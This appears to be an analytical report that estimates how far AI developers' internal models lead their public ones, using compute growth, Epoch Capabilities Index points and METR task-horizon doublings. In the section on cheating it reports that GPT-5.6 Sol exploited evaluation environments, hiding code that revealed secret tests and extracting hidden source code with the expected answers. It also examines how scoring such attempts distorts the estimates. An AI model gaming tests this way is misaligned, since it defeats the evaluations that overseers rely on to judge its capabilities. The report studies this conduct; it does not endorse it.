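The formula assumes smooth growth, but a developer's largest training run may stay the same size for a year or more and then jump. At fivefold growth a year, a 100-fold jump equals almost three years of the trend. If the internal model is the first after such a jump, the average rate greatly understates its lead in compute. But if the internal and public models come from the same pretrained base, most of the calculated growth in compute has not happened.

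Training compute can also fall from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that extra post-training for reasoning could replace about 90% of pre-training without reducing performance. It lacked the time and data to apply this method at GPT-4.5's scale, so it used a smaller model. An estimate of GPT-5's lead based on the usual growth in training compute would have predicted an increase, when compute probably fell.

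The fivefold trend describes the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the most capable. GPT-5 was an extreme example. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times. Threefold growth over that period is only about 1.6 times a year. Combined with sixfold annual efficiency growth, it would reduce the four-month ratio from 3.1 to 2.1. However, if compute grew that slowly, efficiency must have grown faster to produce the same progress, so lowering only the compute rate probably overcorrects.

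Epoch AI expected that with GPT-6, OpenAI would return to larger training runs. It is unclear whether this happened, because no outside estimate of training compute appears to have been published for GPT-6 Astra or any other closed frontier model of 2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The fivefold rate is therefore an extrapolation for the models that matter most to the hidden capability gap.

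### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is hard to include in the formula. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for generating the attempts, checking them against a reference copy of the model, and updating the model. Outsiders can rarely calculate this for a commercial model because developers publish little about this stage.

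The omission hardly mattered until recently, because most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, a tenfold increase in post-training raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%, although the model may become much better at mathematics and programming. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200. Similar improvements would therefore look like an efficiency gain in the first four months and like growth in compute in the next four.

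Synthetic data makes it even harder to separate gains in efficiency from gains in compute. When a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the large model's contribution looks like better efficiency.

The formula leaves out inference compute, the computation a model uses to respond to a request. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort setting, which makes recent models appear to need less training compute than they would at equal effort. A developer's staff can also get better results from a public model by running it for longer, or in more parallel copies, than customers can afford, even when the effective compute gap is zero.

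### Efficiency may depend on scale

Multiplying the two rates assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations gave modest savings that totaled less than tenfold and did not grow with scale. The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach one performance level, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

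They extrapolated these results to 2023 training budgets and estimated a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales, produced 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Using 2.1 times a year in the four-month example lowers the ratio to 2.2.

This finding also makes the two rates depend on each other. If a few old innovations save more compute as training runs get larger, a developer that trains its next model at the same scale will get little of the measured efficiency growth. The rate also depends on the method used for comparison. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The hidden capability gap is between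 two modern models a few months apart, so a rate measured from 2012 methods may be a poor guide to it.

However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions extend the results by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared training methods and datasets from 2019 onwards and found that better data contributed more than better models. Savings from data may depend less on scale, in which case multiplying the two rates would be safer.

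Efficiency also differs between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. That is far more than a four-month gap amounts to at any rate in the table. An industry average therefore cannot show whether the company with the best internal model has a private method that puts it well ahead of the trend.

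### What a compute ratio leaves out

Even an accurate ratio measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. GPT-4.5 was one of the largest training runs of its time, yet Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The two companies had used their compute for different things.

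The return on compute also differs between subjects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) estimates the best benchmark scores that developers achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. The relationship fitted to older models held well for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematical reasoning the best achievable score kept rising at the same compute. A threefold gap in effective compute could therefore mean a large difference in mathematics and a barely noticeable one elsewhere.

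## Converting months into benchmark and index points

Benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, measure a model's abilities directly. But scores on a single benchmark are capped at 100%, and strong models soon bunch near the top. The ECI avoids this limit, and its frontier has risen by about the same number of points each year since late 2024, so the linear formula applies.

### How the index compares models

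The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and its slope s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, model B on benchmarks 2 and 3, and model C only on benchmark 3. A and B can be compared on benchmark 2, and B and C on benchmark 3, so A can be compared with C through B. With many models and benchmarks, there are many such links.

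The benchmark results determine only the distances between models, so Epoch AI had to choose two scores itself, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5. Only differences between scores are therefore meaningful, so a model at 150 is 20 points ahead of a model at 130, not 15% better.

Even equal differences in index points may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It argues that modelling assumptions set the size of each step, and that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is only a distorted reflection of general capability. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* accepts that the scale means little to people who do not know it,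 but prefers it to the task horizon for measuring general capability because it uses more, and more varied, data. For the hidden capability gap, it is more practical to express the points as a difference between two familiar models.

### Four months is about five points

Epoch AI gives the newest growth rate, 14 points a year since September 2024, based on data from 1 September 2026. It fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that each set a new record on release, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Older estimates are slightly higher. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, put the rate at about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before then. A December 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18.

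A four-month lag converts to 4.7 points at a growth rate of 14 points a year and to 5 points at a rate of 15. The interval of 13 to 18 points a year gives 4.3 to 6 points. At 14 points a year, the two lags measured from the first internal use of Mythos Preview convert to 1.6 points for 42 days and 4 points for 105 days.

An estimated gap of five points means that the best internal model leads the best public one by about as much as GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) leads GPT-5 (150.0). Part of GPT-5.2 Pro's lead comes from using more computation for each answer, since the ordinary GPT-5.2 scores 153.3. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro four months apart, in August and December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also five points apart, but Anthropic released them only ten weeks apart.

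Individual models do not follow the line closely, as those ten weeks suggest. For early November 2026, the line is at 167.7, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model is 164.2 to 173.7. That interval is 9.5 points wide, twice the gap that a four-month lag produces.

The trend can also shift abruptly. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to models without reasoning, and that trend rose by only 6 points a year. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the two trends were already almost 5 points apart, so reasoning brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth afterwards.

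A break in the growth trend can make the conversion underestimate the gap, as it would have on the day before that release. The best public model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0, and OpenAI already had o1-mini, which scores 136.6, so the hidden capability gap was at least 6.6 points. At the old rate of 6 points a year, a four-month lag would have given an estimate of 2 points. Even a lag of ten months, the time since the "Q*" project is known to have existed, would have given only 5 points.

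### Faster growth inside Anthropic

All these rates come from released models, and growth inside the companies may now be faster. METR estimates in its November 2026 report that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi thinks the public models alone could also be explained by Claude Mythos being a single large step with no change in the underlying rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

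If Anthropic's earlier growth was close to 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, 1.9 times that rate is about 27 points a year, and a four-month lag converts to about 9 points. This is a rough upper figure for the industry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news article, says that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, which would make the same lag 6 to 7 points. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. For released models, 14 points a year remains the best-supported rate.

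### Testing the conversion on open and closed models

Nobody outside the companies can check a five-point estimate against the internal frontier, but the formula should work for any two frontiers that follow the same path at different times. Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, described earlier, provides a test. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, which converts to about 5 points, but the measured gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

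The gap in points is the difference between two scores, but the lag depends on a judgement about when one model has matched another, because every index score is an estimate. Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index for each. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, which can happen even when its central score is still clearly lower. The lag under this rule is therefore the time until the open model could plausibly have caught up. It is shorter than the six months under the stricter rule, which requires a higher central score.

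| Rule for catching up | Average lag | Estimate at 14 points a year | Estimate at 15 points a year | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher in at least 5% of samples | 4 months | 4.7 points | 5.0 points | 8 points |
| Higher central score | 6 months | 7.0 points | 7.5 points | 8 points |

The stricter rule removes 70% to 83% of the difference between the estimate and the measured gap. The remaining half point or full point is small compared with the interval of 7 to 11.

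The last day of the comparison, 28 May, shows how the rule has this effect. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 and the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4, a gap of 7.8 points. The best closed score was below 151.6 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the lag is 6.3 months, which converts to between 7.4 and 7.9 points. A more lenient rule might count Kimi K2.6 as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more. GPT-5.2 Pro held the record until early February, so the lag would shrink to 3.7 months and the estimate to less than 5 points.

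An earlier comparison by Epoch AI, published in October 2025, had a similar mismatch. It found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. At 15 points a year, three months converts to 3.75 points, and it converts to less at the slower rates that applied during much of the comparison period, which began in January 2023.

A release lag is simpler because it is the time between two dates, and measuring it doesn't require judging whether two models are level. The mismatch is therefore no reason to raise the four-month estimate from 5 points to 8. It does matter when someone calls internal models "four months ahead" because they seem roughly level with the models the public will have in four months. If "roughly level" allows a difference of two or three points, as the 5% rule in effect does, the true gap in points is larger than the formula gives.

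The test is also an imperfect guide to hidden models. Epoch AI thinks the test probably understates how far open models trail, partly because they tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because they are tuned more to the public ones. That should matter less for the hidden capability gap when the same company built both the internal and the public model. Epoch AI also notes that closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so the hidden capability gap is in addition to the 8 points.

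### Old scores change

According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points. That is a large change when the estimated gap is only five points. Between the May and September 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7 and Kimi K2.6 fell from 151.6 to 151.0. The difference between their scores grew from 7.8 to 10.7 points, although neither model had changed.

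With the September scores, the average gap between open and closed models from January to May is about 9 points instead of 8. Gaps can also shrink between editions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, was almost 6 points behind GPT-5 in the October 2025 index and 3 points behind a year later. Scores for an internal and a public model are comparable only if they come from the same edition of the index, and a growth rate should come from that edition too.

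### Why single benchmarks convert badly

Most developers publish scores on individual benchmarks far more often than index points, but multiplying a lag by the growth in one of those scores can give an impossible result. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a benchmark that tests whether models can reason about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months, or 5.2 percentage points a month. Four months at that rate is 21 points. Adding this to a public score of 80% gives an internal score of 101%, which is above the maximum of 100%.

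The formula fails because scores follow an S-curve. Weak models fail nearly every task, so early improvements hardly change the score. The score then climbs quickly as models learn to solve tasks of typical difficulty. It flattens again when only a few hard tasks are left, and errors in the answer key can keep it from reaching 100%. At that stage the benchmark is saturated, and two models with very different abilities can get almost the same score.

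A better method converts the score into odds, the number of successes for each failure. A score of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 80% is 4 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, has no upper or lower limit:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

The ECI formula implies that a benchmark's log-odds equal s × (C − D). If capability rises by the same number of index points each year, the log-odds also rise by a constant amount, so the linear conversion works again.

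On the furniture benchmark, the log-odds rose from −0.94 to 1.39 in 10 months, a gain of 2.33. Four months of progress at that rate adds 0.93, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The same gain in log-odds can change the score by very different amounts, depending on the starting score.

| Public score | Score after four months of progress | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 |
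| 20% | 39% | 19 |
| 50% | 72% | 22 |
| 80% | 91% | 11 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

If an internal model scores 98% on a benchmark and the best public model scores 95%, the internal model leads by only 3 points but fails 60% fewer tasks. On a benchmark where the best public model scores 50%, the same capability lead would be worth 22 points.

The log-odds method still needs a growth rate for each benchmark, and both growth rates and lags differ between subjects. Epoch AI found that open models trail by about seven months on the furniture benchmark and by six to seven months on an index of cyberattack and defence skills, compared with four months on the general index.

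### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

A growth rate is hardest to estimate when a new method suddenly makes a benchmark solvable. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all the environments. According to the foundation, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score at release, 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

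In March, every leading model scored below 1%, and the benchmark was too new to have earlier results, so there was no growth rate to extrapolate. If each model had been released exactly four months after its first internal use, the internal frontier in late March would have matched the public frontier in late July. The hidden capability gap on this benchmark would then have been about 30 percentage points, but outsiders could not have calculated it.

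By late July there were enough scores to calculate a growth rate, about 7 points a month. Extending it in a straight line predicted roughly 40% for early September, far below the actual 62.7%. The log-odds method would have come much closer, predicting 66% if the calculation starts from the benchmark's release in March and 56% if it starts from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. However, two scores are weak evidence for a trend, and the method cannot start from a score of zero, which has no log-odds.

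Epoch AI's general index rose at its long-run rate between Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6), gaining 6.6 points in five and a half months, or about 14 points a year. Between these two models, each index point corresponded to a gain of about 0.67 in log-odds on ARC-AGI-3. On the furniture benchmark, at the usual rate of index growth, a point corresponded to a gain of about 0.2. An ordinary five-point gap on the index can therefore coincide with a very large gap on one benchmark and a modest gap on another.

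The way a developer runs a test can affect the score more than the model does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. The same day, the foundation tested it on a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory, and it scored 99.9%. In log-odds, that difference is larger than all the progress on the standard harness between March and September. A company that tests an internal model with its own harness could therefore report a large lead over the public frontier even if the model were no better.

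## Converting months into task-horizon doublings

Task horizons express the hidden capability gap in hours of skilled human work, which most readers find easier to picture than index points or effective compute. Dividing the lag by the doubling time gives the gap in doublings. Converting that to hours also requires the task horizon of the best public model, which METR could no longer measure precisely by 2026 because frontier models had become too strong.

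### How METR estimates a horizon

METR first times people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

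success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its predicted success rate is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of t as the measure of difficulty.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. The slope of a straight line fitted to the points gives the doubling time.

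A horizon describes how hard a task is, and AI agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The eight days that Claude Fable 5.2 spent on its prototype operating system are therefore not a horizon of eight days. Success rates also vary among tasks at a model's horizon, so the model does not succeed half the time on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first task set. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

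### The four-month example

The number of doublings is the lag divided by the doubling time, and the ratio is 2 raised to that number. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks. The doubling times differ only in how far back the data go.

| Data used | Doubling time | Doublings in four months | Four-month ratio | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
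| Since 2019 | 197 days | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.4 | 2.6 | 17 |

Later estimates of the doubling time are closest to the middle row. Poleg, whose online dashboard charts METR's results, lists doubling times of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole period, using data up to April 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the trend as a doubling every four months. At that rate, a four-month lag is one doubling, so the best internal model can handle tasks twice as long as the best public model can. At the same rate, the 42-day and 105-day lags measured from the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview give task-length ratios of 1.3 and 1.8.

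The capabilities index gives a similar rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index frontier rises by 14 points a year, which would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. This check is rough because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

### Why the fitting window matters

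The line through all the data since 2019 averages several years of slower growth with a faster recent period. If the pace changed around 2024, the early models are a poor guide to the last four months. But a short window contains few models, so one unusual release can change the slope. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the doubling time since 2024.

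The choice of window matters more as the lag gets longer. Depending on the window, the ratio ranges from 1.5 to 2.6 for a four-month lag and from 3.6 to 17 for a one-year lag. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR employee, illustrates the effect on forecasts. When the employee made predictions for 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The 89-day rate would have implied more than 100 hours. Within about a month, the employee thought the original forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

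The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the AI models had not changed. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. This revision alone raises the ratio between task horizons four months apart from 2.2 to 2.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

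Some doublings are also easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time for a task doubles. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

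This could make the recent rates look too fast. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and GPT-4o's was about five, so the windows that start in 2023 and 2024 both include the easy stretch, which frontier models have now passed. Comparing two later models excludes that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. A doubling time of about four months therefore looks sound for 2025, but the 89-day figure may be too short.

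### Whether the faster rate will last

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that the recent pace depends on developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they can do only while it uses a small share of their compute. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, far slower than the tenfold increase every four months that Epoch AI cited for reasoning training. If the doubling time returned to seven months, a four-month lag would give a ratio of 1.5.

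METR reports no evidence of a slowdown in its tracker, last updated in May 2026. According to Zvi, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI-assisted research, which may be a new source of speed.

The faster rate may apply mainly to work that software can check automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way and reinforcement learning works well. METR's tasks can also be checked automatically. Four months is therefore a reasonable central doubling time for estimating the hidden gap in software skills, but it may overstate the gap in work that is harder to check.

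### The measurement ceiling

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models usually fail. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even this larger set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

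Estimates were already imprecise below that limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate, while the gap under study is a single doubling. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact; a slowdown would have been just as hard to detect.

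METR published a new set of evaluations on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the set includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The 16-hour warning applied to the older tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models, so the new tasks can improve estimates of the public frontier without revealing the internal one.

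The update also shows how much the horizon depends on the type of task. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An internal model with twice the horizon on checkable software tasks may have little or no advantage on work like this.

### How cheating changes the score

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

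| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Both simple alternatives have flaws. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

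The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, entirely because of a choice about scoring. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about 18 months of progress. If a developer reported an internal model's horizon under one scoring rule and outsiders measured the public model under another, the difference in rules could account for almost all of the apparent gap. A fair comparison needs the same tasks, the same agent software and the same treatment of cheating.

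### 50% and 80% horizons

A model that succeeds half the time may be of limited use to someone who cannot easily check its work, so METR also reports the much shorter horizon for 80% success. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

The gap measured in doublings can still be the same at both levels. The log-odds of 80% success are 1.39, so the logistic curve gives:

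80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(1.39 ÷ β)

If two models have the same β, the last term cancels out of the ratio of their horizons. The GPT-5 results fit this well. GPT-5 raised the previous records, 1 hour 50 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, by a factor of about 1.25 each. METR also finds very similar long-run trends at the two levels.

The two ratios diverge if β changes, which may be happening in real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the rate at which its agents completed research tasks on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through those two points for each month, with each group placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That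 is one doubling every five months, fairly close to METR's rate. But on the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, because success came to depend less on task length.

These figures are rough, especially at 80%, where the curve extends far beyond the two groups. Naam also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that the 80% horizons predicted from the capabilities index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and argues that the difference is growing.

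If benchmark tasks differed from real work by a constant factor, the ratio between two models' time horizons would be unaffected, but a growing difference would change it. On the OpenAI curves, four months of progress multiplies the 50% horizon by 1.7 and the 80% horizon by only 1.2. A company whose unreleased model has twice the benchmark horizon of the best public model may therefore gain much less in the work it can hand over without close checking.

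Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial, and its sample of human testers too small and biased, to infer much about real work from the horizon. METR acknowledges that its tasks need no cooperation with others and rarely penalise mistakes. These limitations are a strong reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace 12 hours of an employee's work, but they are a weaker objection to comparing two models on the same tasks.

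### Cyber horizons

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. The UK AI Security Institute tracks horizons for cybersecurity tasks, which have their own doubling time, so an estimate of hidden hacking ability should use that rate. If cyber horizons doubled every three months, for instance, a four-month lag would give a ratio of about 2.5, instead of the 2 implied by a four-month doubling time.

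The lag may differ as well, because safety restrictions can keep new hacking skills from most customers even after a model's release.

### When the rate is known but the level is not

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons used to calculate it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the trend line on a log scale moves up or down but keeps its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

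ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. The horizon estimates for recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

An estimate can therefore give the ratio of the internal horizon to the public one without giving either in hours. Suppose the best public model scored like GPT-5.6 Sol and the best internal model was one doubling ahead. The internal horizon would be about 23 hours under METR's usual rule, 142 hours if METR discarded cheating attempts, and over 540 hours if it counted them as successes, but it would be twice the public horizon in each case. If outsiders knew only that the public horizon exceeded 16 hours, they could infer from a one-doubling lead that the internal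 one exceeded 32, provided that the growth rate measured on shorter tasks still holds for longer ones.

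## How the gap changes with release steps, longer delays and faster progress

Multiplying the growth rate by the lag gives the average gap over a period in which neither changes. On a particular day the gap can be well above or below that average, because new models arrive at intervals. The average rises when developers hold models longer or when their internal research speeds up. Outsiders who rely on public trends notice both changes late.

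### The gap moves in steps

Suppose internal capability rises only when a developer finishes a new model, and the developer releases every model unchanged after the same lag. Public capability then rises in the same steps as internal capability, delayed by that lag. The gap grows by the new model's capability gain when the model enters internal use and shrinks by the same amount when the model is released.

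At a growth rate of 15 points a year, with a new model every three months, each step is 3.75 points. If the lag is 1.5 months, only the company has the newest model for the first half of each three-month cycle, and the gap is 3.75 points. In the second half, everyone has the same model and the gap is zero. The average gap is 1.9 points, which matches the formula's result, but the gap is never 1.9 points on any given day.

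With a lag of four months, the developer finishes a second model before it releases the first. The gap is then two steps, or 7.5 points, for one month in every three, and one step for the other two. The average is 5 points. Larger, less frequent steps don't change the average, but they make the gap vary more. With one new model a year and a lag of 1.5 months, the gap would be 15 points for about six weeks and zero for the rest of the year, and would still average 1.9 points.

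Outsiders can therefore estimate the gap on a given date more accurately by checking how recently the leading developer released a model. In the example with the 1.5-month lag, the gap is zero on the day after a release and 3.75 points on the day before one.

### Progress between releases

At the other extreme, internal capability rises a little every day and the public gets a snapshot now and then. The snapshot is already L months old when it comes out, because the developer froze it for testing. It keeps ageing until the next release, T months later, so its age rises from L to L + T. On average:

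mean delay = L + T/2

With the same numbers as before, a lag of 1.5 months and a release every three months, the mean delay is 3 months and the average gap is 3.75 points, twice the average in the step model. The gap never closes. It falls to 1.9 points just after a release and grows to 5.6 points just before the next one.

When releases are irregular, a day picked at random is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one, simply because long intervals contain more days. The formula becomes:

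mean delay = L + E[T²] / (2E[T])

Here E[T] is the average interval and E[T²] is the average of the squared intervals. If the intervals alternate between one month and five, the average is still three months, but the second term rises from 1.5 months to 2.2. The mean delay is then 3.7 months and the average gap is 4.6 points.

Real release dates are less uneven than that. Epoch AI lists the non-reasoning models that set index records between GPT-4o in May 2024 and an updated Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The five intervals between them range from 28 to 96 days and average 54. Half the average interval is 27 days, while the formula for irregular releases gives 32. The extra five days correspond to about 0.2 points, so the irregularity matters far less than the choice between the step model and the continuous one.

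In the continuous model, the lag L starts on the day the developer freezes the version it will release. Adding T/2 to a lag measured from first internal use would count part of the wait twice, because the AI model was still improving for some of that time.

### Which model fits actual development

Actual development falls between the two. A new pretrained base is a step, but post-training then improves it gradually. The recent record at Anthropic looks more like the continuous model. According to the dates in The Indian Express, Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training a month or two apart, and Anthropic had released none of them when METR reported. If each was better than the one before, the internal frontier advanced three times without a matching public release, and a later release may include several of those advances at once. Public releases would then reflect internal progress only at intervals,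 rather than reproducing each advance after a delay. In that case, a total delay of four months could consist of 2.5 months of testing plus 1.5 months, which is half of a three-month release interval.

Competition makes the public frontier's steps smaller and more frequent. Suppose three equally capable developers each release a model every three months, after 1.5 months of testing. If they space their releases evenly, the public gets a new model every month, the mean delay falls from 3 months to 2, and the average gap falls from 3.75 points to 2.5. If the release dates are random, the average time since the latest release is T/(n + 1) for n developers who each release every T months, or 0.75 months here. The mean delay is then 2.25 months and the average gap is 2.8 points. When one developer is clearly ahead, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview, its rivals' releases do not move the public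 frontier, so the single-developer formula applies.

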